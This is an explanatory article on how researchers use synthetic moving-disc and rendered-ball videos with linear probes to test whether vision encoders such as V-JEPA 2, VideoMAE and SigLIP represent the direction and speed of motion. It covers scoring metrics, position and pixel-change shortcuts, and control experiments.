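# Testing with synthetic video whether vision models represent the direction and speed of motion

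## Direction, speed and how a probe looks for them

Synthetic motion stimuli are short computer-generated videos whose creator sets the direction and speed of everything that moves. Researchers show them to vision models, which are neural networks that take in images or video, and then look for signs of that motion in the model's internal activity or its answers. Psychologists and neuroscientists used this method with people and animals long before neural networks existed to test. Some of the stimuli, such as drifting gratings and clouds of moving dots, come from their experiments.

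In real footage, the direction of motion is almost always mixed with other cues. Dropped objects move down the image, and a camera that pans left shifts the whole scene to the right. *Which Way Did It Move?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists the factors mixed with apparent direction in real video: camera motion, occlusion, object identity, scene layout, changes of scale and the meaning of the event. A model that answers "down" for a clip of a falling cup may have recognised a fall from one frame.

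In a synthetic clip, the experimenter can change the direction of motion while holding colour, shape, background and speed fixed. The labels are exact because the program that draws the frames also moves the object. The experimenter can also balance the classes. Lee and colleagues made 1,500 clips each of leftward, rightward, upward and downward motion for every visual setting in their synthetic benchmark, so a model that always answers "left" scores exactly 25%. However, a bare scene can let a model rely on an easier cue, such as the object's position, and success on it may not carry over to more complex video.

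### Velocity, speed and angle

The velocity of an object in a video is a pair of numbers, (vx, vy), giving how many pixels it moves right and up from one frame to the next. A disc that shifts 3 pixels right and 4 pixels up per frame has velocity (3, 4). Its speed is the length of this vector, √(3² + 4²) = 5 pixels per frame, and its direction is the vector's angle, about 53 degrees anticlockwise from rightward. Speed and angle are the polar form of the velocity and hold the same information as the pair, since vx = speed × cos(angle) and vy = speed × sin(angle).

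The polar form is useful because speed and direction can vary separately. If the disc reverses, its velocity becomes (−3, −4), which changes the angle to 233 degrees but leaves the speed at 5. If it instead moves twice as fast in the original direction, the speed becomes 10 and the angle stays at 53 degrees. A network could therefore represent one without the other, and a probe for vx alone would mix the two. For this reason, *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) labels its clips with velocity in both Cartesian and polar form.

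Direction here has a sign, so left and right are different directions even though both lie along the same horizontal line. Direction and speed both refer to motion across the image, so a ball rolling quickly straight away from the camera may barely move in the image.

### Why an angle needs two numbers

A model can learn to predict speed as an ordinary number, but direction is an angle, which wraps around at 360 degrees. Directions of 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same, yet a model trained to predict the raw number is penalized for an error of 358 for predicting one instead of the other. If it predicts their average, 180, it gives the opposite direction.

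Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks*, attribute the problem to a jump in the scale. Somewhere on the circle, two neighbouring directions must get numbers at opposite ends of the scale, and networks fit such jumps badly. For rotations in a plane, they propose predicting the cosine and sine of the angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle of radius 1, so that neighbouring directions have neighbouring targets. *SoK* (2021), a survey of how vision systems encode the heading of vehicles, points out that one of the two numbers would not be enough. A cosine of 0.6 fits both the disc moving up and to the right at 53 degrees and a disc moving down and to the right at −53 degrees, so the sine is needed to tell them apart.

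The target for the disc is (0.6, 0.8), its velocity divided by its speed. A prediction rarely falls exactly on the unit circle, but its angle can still be used as the predicted direction.

Mean angular error is one of two common scores. It is the angle between the predicted and true directions, taken the short way round so that it never exceeds 180 degrees, and averaged over the clips. Chance is 90 degrees when the directions are evenly spread. With eight directions 45 degrees apart, for instance, guessing the same one every time gives errors of 0, 45, 45, 90, 90, 135, 135 and 180 degrees, which average 90.

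The other score, R-squared, compares the squared errors of the predictions with those of a dull rival that always predicts the average target:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

A perfect predictor scores 1 and the dull rival scores 0. Negative values are possible on new clips, and they mean that the predictions did worse than the average would have done. For evenly spread directions the average target is the centre of the circle, and every true target lies at distance 1 from it. If the predictions also lie on the circle and each misses by an angle δ, the formula reduces to R² = 2 cos δ − 1. An error of 5 degrees then gives 0.99, an error of 30 degrees gives 0.73, and an error of 60 degrees gives 0. An R-squared of 0.7 can thus go with directions that are a good way off. (Joseph and colleagues report one probe with an R-squared of 0.99 and a mean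 error of 4.9 degrees, close to what the formula gives, though they scored that probe on the same clips they had fitted it to.)

Neither mean angular error nor R-squared detects features that encode the axis of motion but not the direction along it. For example, if the features distinguish horizontal from vertical movement but not left from right, a predictor that picks between the two opposite directions at random is exactly right half the time and wrong by 180 degrees the other half. Its mean error is 90 degrees, the same as for pure guessing. A
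predictor that minimises squared error instead predicts the midpoint between the two directions, which gives an R-squared of 0. A four-way choice between left, right, up and down would show that the features encode the axis, because 50% of answers would be correct, compared with 25% for pure guessing.

### From frames to tokens

Most of these networks are transformers, which work on a list of vectors, so a video encoder first cuts the clip into pieces. In the set-up that Joseph and colleagues describe, a clip has 16 frames of 224 × 224 pixels. The encoder divides each frame into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, each 16 pixels on a side. It then groups the frames into consecutive pairs and joins the two patches at each position into one block. This gives 196 positions at each of 8 time steps, or 1,568 blocks. The encoder turns each block into one vector, called a token. In the "Large" version of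 the V-JEPA 2 encoder, a token has 1,024 numbers.

The tokens then pass through a stack of layers (24 in that encoder). In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token, and a small network then transforms each token separately. After every layer there is still one vector for each place and time step, but in later layers that vector may hold information from anywhere in the clip.

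A token that covers two frames can contain a trace of motion from the start, because the disc shifts 5 pixels between them. Over the whole clip, the disc moves 45 pixels across and 60 up, passing through several patches, and only attention between tokens can join the pieces of its path.

### The models

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's V-JEPA 2 encoders, which have up to about a billion parameters, on more than a million hours of internet video. During training, they removed patches from each clip, and a second network predicted the features that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computed for those patches from the full clip. Because the objective doesn't require predicting pixels, the encoder can drop unpredictable detail, such as the position of each leaf on a tree.

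In *VideoMAE*, Tong, Song and colleagues (2022) hid 90 to 95% of each clip and trained the network to reconstruct the missing pixels themselves. They hid the same places in every frame because otherwise the network could often copy a missing patch from the frame before or after. *VideoMAE V2* (2023) scaled the method up to a billion parameters, and Joseph and colleagues probed that version.

SigLIP is an image encoder. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, trained it on images paired with text, so that an image's features match its own text and not the others. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, added captioning and masked prediction to the training. Given a video, an encoder of this kind processes each frame separately, so none of its features depends on more than one frame. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) states this limit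 formally for a related kind of single-frame features. They can encode position and pose but not the rate at which these change, although a pair of frames can make that rate decodable.

A probe may therefore be able to read direction from a frame-wise encoder if it receives the frames' features in order, but then the probe, not the encoder, compares the frames. If the features are first averaged over time, the probe cannot distinguish a clip from the same clip played backwards. The two clips show opposite directions of motion, but they contain the same frames and so have the same average.

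A video-language model joins a vision encoder to a language model to answer questions about a clip. A projector, a small network between the two, converts visual features into vectors that the language model can process alongside the words of the question. LLaVA-Video-7B, the model Lee and colleagues examine most closely, has a SigLIP encoder, a two-layer projector and a language model with seven billion parameters.

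### What a probe does

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read one quantity from the features of a frozen network, whose weights no longer change. A linear probe takes a feature vector h and returns Wh + b. For direction, W has two rows, one for the sine of the angle and one for the cosine. If h contains 1,024 numbers, the probe has 2,050 adjustable values, while the frozen encoder has hundreds of millions of weights.

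The probe is deliberately small because a powerful enough one could work out the direction for itself, and its success would then be no evidence about the network. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about how simple a probe should be, with some preferring simple probes and others the best-performing one. One safeguard is a control task with arbitrary labels. If the probe learns those as well, its score is probably due to its own capacity.

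Even a linear probe can memorise its training clips. The constant-velocity set of Joseph and colleagues has 392 clips, fewer than the 1,024 numbers in a feature vector, so a linear probe can fit almost any labels. The probe therefore has to be tested on clips kept out of training. If those clips are nearly identical to training clips, the probe can score well by matching them. Joseph and colleagues used grouped five-fold cross-validation, which keeps related clips in the same fold. They trained on four folds, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each fold had been the test set. Lee and colleagues tested on start and end points that the training clips did not contain.

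A clip yields 1,568 vectors but has only one direction. Mean pooling averages the vectors into a single one for the probe. Because a linear probe only multiplies and adds, applying it to the average gives the same result as applying it to each vector and averaging the outputs. A direction signal therefore survives pooling if it has the same form everywhere, but partly cancels if its form differs from patch to patch. The background also dilutes the signal, by about twentyfold for a disc that fills 10 of the 196 patches.

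Patch-by-patch probing trains a separate probe at each position in the frame, so it avoids averaging across positions and shows where the information is. An attentive probe learns which tokens to weight most, but it is no longer a plain linear readout. The choice of probe can change the score considerably. *Video Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) cites a gain of 17% on an action-recognition dataset from attentive probing of V-JEPA-type features. In *Geometry-Guided Camera Motion Understanding in VideoLLMs* (2026), a probe for camera movement lost accuracy when average pooling replaced a step that combines information across time. A low score after mean pooling is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

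### Four claims that are easy to run together

"The model represents motion direction" can mean at least four things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that direction is decodable, meaning that a probe can read it from the features of clips it did not train on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining networks, warns that such information may be left over from earlier processing and never used by later processing. The network may not even have learned it from motion. When *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) compared a network trained on simulated fluids with several controls, probes read fluid quantities at least as well from two controls whose training contained no real physics. Part of any probe's score may come from the input and the architecture, so an untrained or differently trained network makes a good comparison.

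A stronger claim is that the network represents direction independently of position and appearance. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) illustrates the risk with an example from language, where a probe for grammatical category may succeed by identifying the word, because the word reveals the category. Similarly, a probe for direction may rely on the disc's position, or on its colour if the colours are unevenly distributed across directions. The remedy is to change the position or appearance between training and test. Joseph and colleagues, for example, trained probes on one half of the frame and tested them on the other. Training on red discs and testing on blue squares is the corresponding check for appearance.

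A probe score cannot show whether the network uses direction. Testing that requires changing the internal signal and checking whether something later changes with it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) did this in vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the objects' tokens, but swapping those tokens did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, swapping changed the prediction even though probes found little there. An encoder such as V-JEPA 2 is harder to test because by itself it gives no answer that could change. Researchers who intervene on its features, as *Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* did with synthetic clips in eight directions, have to choose some later quantity to measure, and the evidence that the model uses direction is only as good as that choice. If the quantity is another probe's reading,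 the experiment shows control over what probes read, which is weaker evidence than a change in something the model itself predicts.

The last claim, that the model can report the direction, applies to video-language models and is tested by asking them. The wording of the question matters. Lee and colleagues offer four options and shuffle their order for every clip, so a model has to connect the motion with the word "left" and then with the letter beside that word. They found that a model can fail at this even when the direction can be decoded from inside it. A correct answer doesn't guarantee the stronger claims either, because a model that infers the direction from the disc's starting position will also answer correctly.

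## One disc crossing the screen, and how its position gives the direction away

The simplest motion stimulus is a single disc that moves in a straight line at constant speed over a plain background. The camera is still, and no other object or event suggests a direction. A model can still identify the direction without detecting motion, because a disc that has been moving right tends to be on the right side of the screen.

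### Guessing left or right from one position

In the ball clips of Joseph and colleagues, a camera looks down on a ball rolling across a floor. The ball starts at a point chosen uniformly at random between −2 and 2 metres on each axis, and its speed is a whole number of metres per second from 1 to 7. Each clip has 16 frames at 24 frames per second. There are 15 gaps between the frames, so the ball rolls for 15/24 = 0.625 seconds from the first frame to the last. The figures below are calculated exactly from these published parameters, and Joseph and colleagues do not report them.

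In a set of clips where the ball rolls only left or right, half of them each way, a probe could realistically have access only to the ball's average horizontal position, because mean pooling averages any position signal over the clip. If the ball travels a distance d, its average position is d/2 to the right of its starting point when it rolls right and d/2 to the left when it rolls left. The starting points spread evenly from −2 to 2, so the averages spread evenly from −2 + d/2 to 2 + d/2 for right-rolling balls and from −2 − d/2 to 2 − d/2 for left-rolling balls.

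The best strategy is to guess "right" whenever the average is above 0. A right-rolling ball has an average above 0 with probability (2 + d/2)/4, and left-rolling balls mirror this, so

P(correct) = 0.5 + d/8, up to a maximum of 1.

The last frame alone reveals more about the direction, because by then the ball has moved the full distance d from its start instead of half. The formula becomes 0.5 + d/4.

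| Speed (m/s) | Distance travelled (m) | Correct from average position | Correct from last frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 58% | 66% |
| 2 | 1.25 | 66% | 81% |
| 3 | 1.875 | 73% | 97% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 81% | 100% |
| 5 | 3.125 | 89% | 100% |
| 6 | 3.75 | 97% | 100% |
| 7 | 4.375 | 100% | 100% |
| All speeds | 2.5 | 81% | 92% |

The same rule works however fast the disc moves and whatever order the frames are in.

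The full set also contains diagonal directions, for which the R-squared of a linear prediction of the angle's cosine and sine is a fairer comparison. Along one axis, the variance of the average position is 2.31, with 1.33 from the random start and 0.98 from the motion. Its covariance with the cosine is 0.625, and the cosine has a variance of 0.5, so R² = 0.625² / (2.31 × 0.5) = 0.34. The same calculation for the position in the last frame gives 0.60. The real clips will scatter around these values because they include only seven starting points for each combination of direction and speed. An R-squared of 0.3 or even 0.6 on such clips is therefore no evidence of motion detection. A value close to 1 requires more than one position, because a single position reveals little about the direction at 1 metre per second.

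### Why better starting points do not remove the cue

When a disc moves in a straight line on a bounded screen, at least one frame will reveal the direction on its own, however the designer chooses the starting points.

Suppose right-moving discs start at an average position a, left-moving discs start at an average position b, and all of them move s pixels per frame. After t frames the averages are a + st and b − st. If a frame carries no information about direction, the averages must be equal. This requires a = b in the first frame and b − a = 2s in the second. Both can hold only if s is 0, meaning the discs aren't moving.

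No distribution of starting points can hide the direction in every frame, because it would have to be unchanged by a shift of 2s. Every strip of width 2s would then have the same probability as the strip beside it, and infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1.

The designer can, however, choose which frames reveal the direction. If discs travel every path in both directions equally often, neither the average position over the clip nor the midpoint of the path indicates the direction, but the first and last frames become stronger cues. On a screen of width W, a disc that travels a distance D to the right without leaving the screen has to start in the leftmost W − D, and a disc that travels left has to start in the rightmost W − D. If all permitted starting points are equally likely, the best guess from the first frame alone is correct with probability 0.5 + D/(2(W − D)). This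 is 67% when D is a quarter of W. It reaches 100% when D is half of W, because every right-moving disc then starts in the left half of the screen and every left-moving disc in the right half.

In Lee and colleagues' synthetic clips, the object stays in the frame throughout and moves at least a minimum distance, so an object that starts beside the right edge cannot be moving right. They randomise the start and end points and describe this as reducing position shortcuts. "Reducing" is accurate, because a larger screen or a shorter path weakens the cue but never removes it.

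Wrap-around motion prevents the disc's position from giving away its direction. If a disc that leaves at one edge re-enters at the opposite edge, the screen is in effect a circle, and an even distribution on a circle stays even however far it shifts. So if the starting points are evenly distributed, the disc is equally likely to be anywhere in every frame, whichever way it moves. The same is true of an endless texture, such as stripes or dots that fill the frame and enter on one side as they leave on the other. If the texture's initial offset is random, no single frame favours either direction. A texture also avoids the odd sight of a disc vanishing at one edge and appearing at the other.

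### A linear probe can compare the frames itself

A probe that receives the features of all the frames side by side can do much better than guess from one position. Suppose that an encoder processes each frame separately, and that a set of weights w reads the disc's horizontal position from the features of any frame. A linear probe can apply w to the last frame and −w to the first, and ignore the rest. Its output is then

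(position in last frame) − (position in first frame).

If a ball starts at 1.2 metres and rolls 2.5 metres, subtracting its starting position from its final position gives 3.7 − 1.2 = 2.5 when it rolls right and −1.3 − 1.2 = −2.5 when it rolls left. The starting point cancels out, so the sign always gives the correct direction. The encoder only had to locate the ball in still images, and the probe compared the frames.

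This explains how a linear probe that Lee and colleagues trained on the frozen SigLIP encoder inside LLaVA-Video could choose the right one of four directions 99.8% of the time, even though the encoder never processes two frames together. They also use the subtraction deliberately in a training method. They subtract each frame's features from those of the next frame, average the differences over the patches, and train a linear layer to predict the object's direction of movement from the result.

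Subtraction and position cues can hide differences between encoders. In *V-JEPA-LM*, Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) trained linear probes to tell leftward from rightward motion. The probes reached 97.4% on SigLIP, 98.8% on the Large version of V-JEPA 2.1, 97.5% on ViCLIP (a video encoder trained on videos paired with text), and 95.7% on VideoMAE. Kim and colleagues note that the position in the first time step is enough to solve the task with either SigLIP or V-JEPA, so the task does not separate the two. They do not conclude that SigLIP, which encodes still images, represents the direction of motion better than VideoMAE, even though it scored higher.

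These scores come from real rather than synthetic video. Kim and colleagues took 1,200 clips from Something-Something v2, a collection of short videos of people handling objects, and paired each clip with its mirror image. A cup that someone pushes from left to right usually starts on the left, and in the mirror image it starts on the right. The first frame is therefore a strong cue to direction in these clips, whereas in the ball clips every frame except the first reveals the direction.

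The differences between models appear when the readout can't use each token's place and time. Kim and colleagues also averaged all the tokens of each clip and classified the result with a simple template, the average difference between clips with rightward and leftward motion. SigLIP then scored 49% and ViCLIP 50%, which is chance. The Large V-JEPA encoder scored 70%, a bigger version 81% and VideoMAE 79%. This template is cruder than a trained probe, so a chance score doesn't prove that the information is absent. But SigLIP's near-perfect score clearly depended on where and when each token occurred in the clip.

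With a video encoder, a linear probe can still get direction from position after averaging. The encoder's tokens carry information about their time step, so attention can produce one feature for a disc on the left early in the clip and a different one for a disc there late in the clip. Both features remain in the average, and the probe can subtract one from the other. The encoder has then combined position with time, which SigLIP does not do, but it has not necessarily compared the disc's positions.

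Wrap-around motion also helps here. If the disc is equally likely to be anywhere in every frame, the features that a frame-wise encoder computes for a given frame have the same average for leftward and rightward clips. A linear probe adds up one contribution per frame, so its average output is also the same for both directions. The features are therefore uncorrelated with the label, and both least-squares and logistic training give weights of zero. Some hand-picked weights would still do fairly well, because subtracting positions fails only when the disc crosses the edge, but standard training doesn't produce them. A frame-wise encoder should thus score at chance with a linear probe on new wrapped clips, and an encoder that succeeds must have combined information from several frames.

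### Cues that vary with speed

Speed is even easier to read without following an object, because many simple quantities grow with it.

When every clip has the same number of frames, a disc that moves twice as fast covers twice the distance, so the spread of its positions gives its speed exactly. Blur can also reveal speed if the renderer imitates a camera with a finite exposure. The disc is then smeared along its path, so a single frame shows its speed and axis of motion, but not which way it is moving along that axis.

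How long an object stays in view also depends on its speed. In Joseph and colleagues' clips, the floor ends 4 metres from its centre. A ball that starts 2 metres from the centre and rolls outward at 7 metres per second passes the edge after about seven frames, while one that rolls at 1 metre per second never reaches it.

The most general cue is the amount of change between frames. When a disc of radius r shifts by a small distance s, it uncovers a crescent of area about 2rs behind it and covers a similar crescent in front, so about 4rs pixels change. For a radius of 10 pixels, a shift of 5 pixels changes about 200 pixels, and a shift of 10 changes about 380. The count is the same in every direction, and it stops growing once the disc moves by more than its own diameter. A token that covers two frames can register this change in the first layer, which may partly explain why Joseph and colleagues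 could read speed from earlier layers than direction.

In *V-JEPA-LM*, Kim and colleagues used real footage to build clips that show the same video twice, one copy above the other, often with one copy playing faster. To check that the labels matched the visible motion, they measured the average pixel difference between consecutive frames in 300 random clips from each of their Something-Something v2 speed sets. In every clip where one copy was faster, that copy also had the larger difference. A program that only summed pixel differences, without matching any object from one frame to the next, could therefore have identified the faster copy in all of these clips.

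### Controls, and what each one rules out

A **single-frame baseline** gives the model or the probe one frame, usually repeated to keep the input the same length, and measures how much of the score remains. Kim and colleagues did this with the middle frame on a group of tests covering speed, object direction and camera movement, and the accuracy of their smaller Qwen3-based model fell from 95.0% to 37.9%, where chance was 33.3%. In the ball clips, the first frame gives 50% and the last gives 92%, so a baseline that used only the first frame would fail to show that position reveals direction. If discs travel every path in both directions, the middle frame is the one that fails to show this. The baseline should therefore test every frame, and the score on the full clip should be compared with the highest single-frame score.

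Shuffling the frames removes their order but keeps all the positions. For the left-or-right ball clips, shuffled frames show the path but not which end came first, so the best possible score is the 81% from the average position, and any higher score requires order. Shuffling is a poor control for speed because it preserves the distances between positions. Results from video-language models fit this difference. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (Rahman, 2026) compared ordered with shuffled frames in two families of models, Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL. On questions about direction, the correct order raised scores by 14 percentage points for Molmo2 and 12 for Qwen3-VL. On questions about speed, it raised them by only 5 points and 1 point, although both families gained 11 points from seeing the whole video instead of a single frame.

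Reversing a clip is a cleaner comparison than shuffling it, because the reversed clip still shows smooth motion. *Before It Fades* (2026) compares the internal states of video-language models on 50 pairs of original and reversed videos. Both versions contain the same images, so any difference between the internal states must come from the order. The difference was largest in the middle-to-late layers and much smaller when the question had nothing to do with time.

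A model can respond correctly to reversal without taking the order from the images. Transformers attach a position index to each token, and a video-language model can use these indices to tell which frame came first. Rahman separated the two sources by playing the frames backwards while leaving the indices in their original order. On 232 questions about the direction of moving objects, where chance was 25%, the two Qwen3-VL models gave the direction shown by the reversed frames 61% and 65% of the time. The two Molmo2 models did so only 5% and 8% of the time, and gave the original direction 62% and 67% of the time. When the indices agreed with the reversed frames, the Molmo2 models gave the reversed direction 65% and 60% of the time, so changing the indices alone flipped their answers.

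Shuffling would not have revealed this. For Molmo2, scrambling only the indices hurt performance nearly as much as scrambling the frames, with a gap of at most 3.4 points. Molmo2 needs the images to locate the object, but it combines that location with the time given by the index, much as a linear probe combines positions from numbered frames. A moving disc is a good stimulus for this test because neither direction is more natural than the other. With Rahman's real videos, most models tended to describe reversed events as if they ran forwards, for example calling a demolition a construction.

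Testing a probe on new start and end points, as Lee and colleagues did, shows that the probe has not memorised individual clips. The probe can still use position to predict direction, because "a disc on the right is moving right" holds for new trajectories as well as old ones. Testing in a new region of the screen removes this cue. If a probe relies on position and is trained on discs in the left half, its dividing line lies somewhere in that half, so every disc in the right half falls on the same side of the line. The probe then classifies every disc there as moving right and scores 50%.

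Training on one half of the frame and testing on the other removes the position cue only if the discs themselves stay in separate halves. Joseph and colleagues describe their half-frame test in terms of patches, but after several layers of attention, a token in one half may contain information about a ball in the other. If the same range of ball positions occurs in training and testing, the position cue can remain despite the split.

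Matching the path length prevents a model from succeeding by registering only how far something moved. *MotionMEM* (2026) includes a test of this type for a robot-control system that compresses 33 frames into a single motion token. A decoder uses the token and the first frame to rebuild the last frame. A case passes if the rebuilt frame is closer to the true last frame than to several alternatives. In up to three of these, the robot's gripper has moved 0.7 to 1.3 times as far as it really did, in a direction at least 45 degrees from the true one. All 579 cases passed. The first frame alone passed in none, but that comparison is weaker than it looks, because another alternative also shows the gripper where it started.

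If slow and fast discs travel the same distance, their clips must differ in duration. A disc that moves 2 pixels per frame for 12 frames covers the same 24 pixels as one that moves 4 pixels per frame for 6 frames. Speed can then be inferred from duration, so the designer has to vary path length and duration independently until neither predicts speed by itself. Pixel change is harder to separate from speed. Varying the disc's size and contrast across clips helps, because a large slow disc can then change as many pixels as a small fast one.

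An **untrained network** has the same architecture but random weights. Random weights still turn a patch that contains the disc into a different token from an empty patch, so a probe can often locate the disc in different frames and subtract its positions. If each token covers two frames, even the first layer of a random network mixes them and keeps some trace of the change. Training accounts only for how much better a probe does on the trained network than on the random one. That improvement may come from locating the disc more precisely rather than from detecting its motion, so the comparison is most informative on wrapped discs, where the disc's location in a single frame doesn't help.

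## A rendered ball shown to V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE

Joseph and colleagues used clips of a moving ball to find the layers of a video encoder at which speed and direction become decodable. They posted the study in February 2026 and published a revised version at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July. In both versions, probes could read speed from the earliest layers, but direction only from about a third of the way through the network. This order is odd if the early speed signal measures motion, because a network that can compute how far a ball moved between two frames would seem to have most of what it needs to compute the ball's direction.

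### The clips

Kubric, the program that made the clips, simulates the physics with one package and draws the frames with another. Each clip shows a sphere 0.6 metres wide on a floor 8 metres square. The camera hangs 10 metres above the floor and never moves, and a single light shines from a fixed direction. The 392 velocity clips cover eight directions, 45 degrees apart, at seven speeds. Friction is zero, so the ball keeps exactly the same velocity throughout. (Nothing sets it turning either, so strictly speaking it slides.)

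In a second set of 280 clips, the ball starts at rest and a constant force accelerates it in one of the same eight directions at 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 metres per second squared. Each combination of direction and acceleration has seven starting points. Joseph and colleagues measured the accelerations in the finished simulations, which were within 0.0001 of the intended values.

If the frame spans about the width of the floor, the ball is 17 pixels wide in a 224-pixel frame, slightly more than one patch. It moves about 1 pixel per frame at the lowest speed and 8 at the highest. Over a whole clip, it touches between 6 and 23 of the 196 patches, and the rest show only floor.

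### Probing every layer

Joseph and colleagues ran the clips through three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and the largest VideoMAE V2 encoder. At every layer, they trained linear probes to predict speed and direction from the mean-pooled tokens. They tried 20 combinations of training settings for the probes, kept the one that did best on validation clips, and scored the probes with the grouped five-fold cross-validation described earlier.

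Comparing layers is more informative than any single score. The clips and the type of probe are the same throughout, so a flaw such as a slightly generous choice of settings should raise the scores at every layer and would not easily produce a jump at one.

The curves for speed and for the size of the acceleration were already high in the early layers. The curve for direction rose later, around layer 8 (counting from 0) of the 24-layer Large model. In the baseline condition of a later experiment, the R-squared for direction reached 0.97.

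Joseph and colleagues call this depth the Physics Emergence Zone. They located it with a different task, in which probes distinguish possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing. Accuracy rose from about 50% to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through V-JEPA 2, whatever the model's size. The largest VideoMAE V2 encoder showed a similar rise, but the smaller ones did not show it reliably.

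Other researchers have since repeated the plausibility test, with mixed results. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reproduces the rise at intermediate depth in V-JEPA 2. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) also finds that information about plausibility is weakest in early layers, with smaller gains and earlier peaks in VideoMAE. But in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), accuracy was already 69.8% at layer 0 and peaked at 70.1% at layer 5, so there was almost no transition. None of these three results concerns the direction of a moving object, so they cannot confirm that direction becomes decodable late.

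The conference version keeps the finding but words it differently. Joseph and colleagues wrote in the first abstract that direction becomes "accessible" only at the zone, and in the later one that physical variables become "linearly accessible" there. The narrower claim fits the evidence better, because a linear probe can miss information that a network holds in another form. The later abstract also includes a comparison with the primate brain that was previously only in the body of the paper.

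### Early speed may be only the amount of change

The amount of change between frames is an especially good cue to speed in these clips, because the ball always has the same size, colour and lighting. At 7 metres per second, the ball moves 0.29 metres per frame, just under its own radius. Up to that speed, the changed area grows nearly in proportion to speed, and at 7 metres per second it is only about 4% smaller than exact proportionality would give.

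The acceleration clips have the same weakness. Every ball starts at rest and every clip lasts equally long, so a ball with twice the acceleration also covers twice the distance, at twice the average speed. Because acceleration can be decoded early, Joseph and colleagues conclude that the network does not need to compute velocity first. But on these clips, a probe trained to predict acceleration could succeed by using average speed or the total amount of change. Separating acceleration from these quantities would require balls with different initial speeds, so that a fast ball could have a small acceleration.

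On real footage, too, a speed score can be well above chance without any motion signal in the encoder. Kim and colleagues trained linear probes to tell clips from half-speed copies, a task where guessing is right 50% of the time. The probes were right 81.2% of the time with the Large V-JEPA 2.1 encoder and 73.5% with SigLIP, which encodes each frame separately.

If the early layers represent speed only as an amount of change, it is less puzzling that the speed curve rises before the direction curve. The ball is about as wide as a patch and usually lies across several. The network can register changed pixels in each patch separately, and mean pooling then adds them up. For direction, it often has to use attention to combine patches, because the evidence for rightward motion, for example, is that the ball left one patch and appeared in the patch to its right. But one layer of attention can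 compare neighbouring patches, so this would explain a delay of one or two layers, but not eight.

None of the published controls separates speed from the amount of change. Separating them would require balls of varied size and contrast. A comparison with an untrained network would show how much of the early speed score comes from training.

### From single places to the whole frame

Joseph and colleagues attribute the delay in direction to how V-JEPA 2 arranges its direction signals. In their account, the early layers already contain these signals, but each is tied to a particular place in the frame. Around layer 8 the signals spread, until a probe can read direction from almost any patch.

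The evidence for this comes from probes at individual patches of the Large model, which did poorly up to layer 7 and improved abruptly at layer 8. In the baseline condition, the per-patch R-squared was 0.72, which corresponds very roughly to an error of 30 degrees. Pooled probes, which received the average over all patches, reached a moderate score earlier and improved more gradually. The sharpness of the transition therefore depends partly on the readout, and the claim that direction is available "only" at the zone is too strong for the pooled probes.

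The abrupt rise at single patches also occurs partly because a given patch rarely contains the ball. Under the assumption above about the frame's width, the ball touches an average of about 14 patches per clip, so a given patch contains it in about 7% of clips and shows an empty floor in the other 93%. If an early layer encoded direction perfectly wherever the ball was and nothing anywhere else, a probe at one patch could explain only about 7% of the variation in direction, an R-squared of 0.07. The probe could do better only once attention carried information about the ball to patches that the ball never touched.

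The jump at layer 8 is therefore good evidence that direction information spreads across the frame at that depth, but poor evidence that the network first computes direction there. The explanation that earlier layers carry local signals does not require direction to be first computed at layer 8.

In the half-frame test, performance on the unfamiliar half improved sharply at the same depth, which suggests that direction is represented similarly in different parts of the frame. The ball's position could still contribute, because the split separates the patches but not the balls.

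### Does direction wait for position?

The delay might instead come from how the network represents position. A probe can infer some of the ball's direction from its position, so if the network needs several layers to represent position, direction will also become easier to read over those layers.

V-JEPA 2 is a plausible candidate for this because of how it handles position. Many transformers add a vector to each token before the first layer to mark its place. V-JEPA 2 instead uses rotary encoding, which leaves the tokens alone and acts inside attention. Each token produces a query vector and a key vector, and the match between one token's query and another's key determines how much information passes between them. The network first rotates both vectors by angles that depend on the tokens' places. For a query q at place m and a key k at place n, the match is

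(R(m)q) · (R(n)k) = q · R(n − m)k,

where R(m) is the rotation for place m. Only the offset n − m matters. For video, the rotations have to cover time as well as the two directions of the image. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) describes how V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, assigns a third of the feature dimensions to height, a third to width and a third to time.

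Moving the ball by exactly one patch therefore moves its tokens by one patch and changes little else. The average over all tokens stays almost the same, apart from small effects of perspective and the frame's border, so a mean-pooled probe at the start of the network gets almost no information about the ball's position.

Rotary networks can still build up a representation of absolute position. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in image transformers by shuffling the image content among the patches, so that any remaining similarity between neighbouring tokens had to come from position. This similarity was present from the start in networks that add position vectors at the input. In four rotary networks, it began near zero and reached 68 to 100% of its peak after four of the twelve layers.

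Layer 4 of 12 is a third of the way through the network, the same fraction of the depth at which Joseph and colleagues find direction. This may be a coincidence, because the networks of Mannes and colleagues process still images and have half as many layers as the Large V-JEPA 2. If the number of layers matters rather than the fraction, position would be available by layer 4 of V-JEPA 2, well before the zone.

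At that depth, position was also easier to decode from some patches than from others. Mannes and colleagues trained probes to identify a patch's row or column out of 14. The probes were right 95 to 100% of the time for patches on the border but only 14 to 56% of the time for patches in the interior, because a network with rotary position embeddings derives absolute position from the edge of the image. The balls all start in the middle of the floor, where this information would be weakest.

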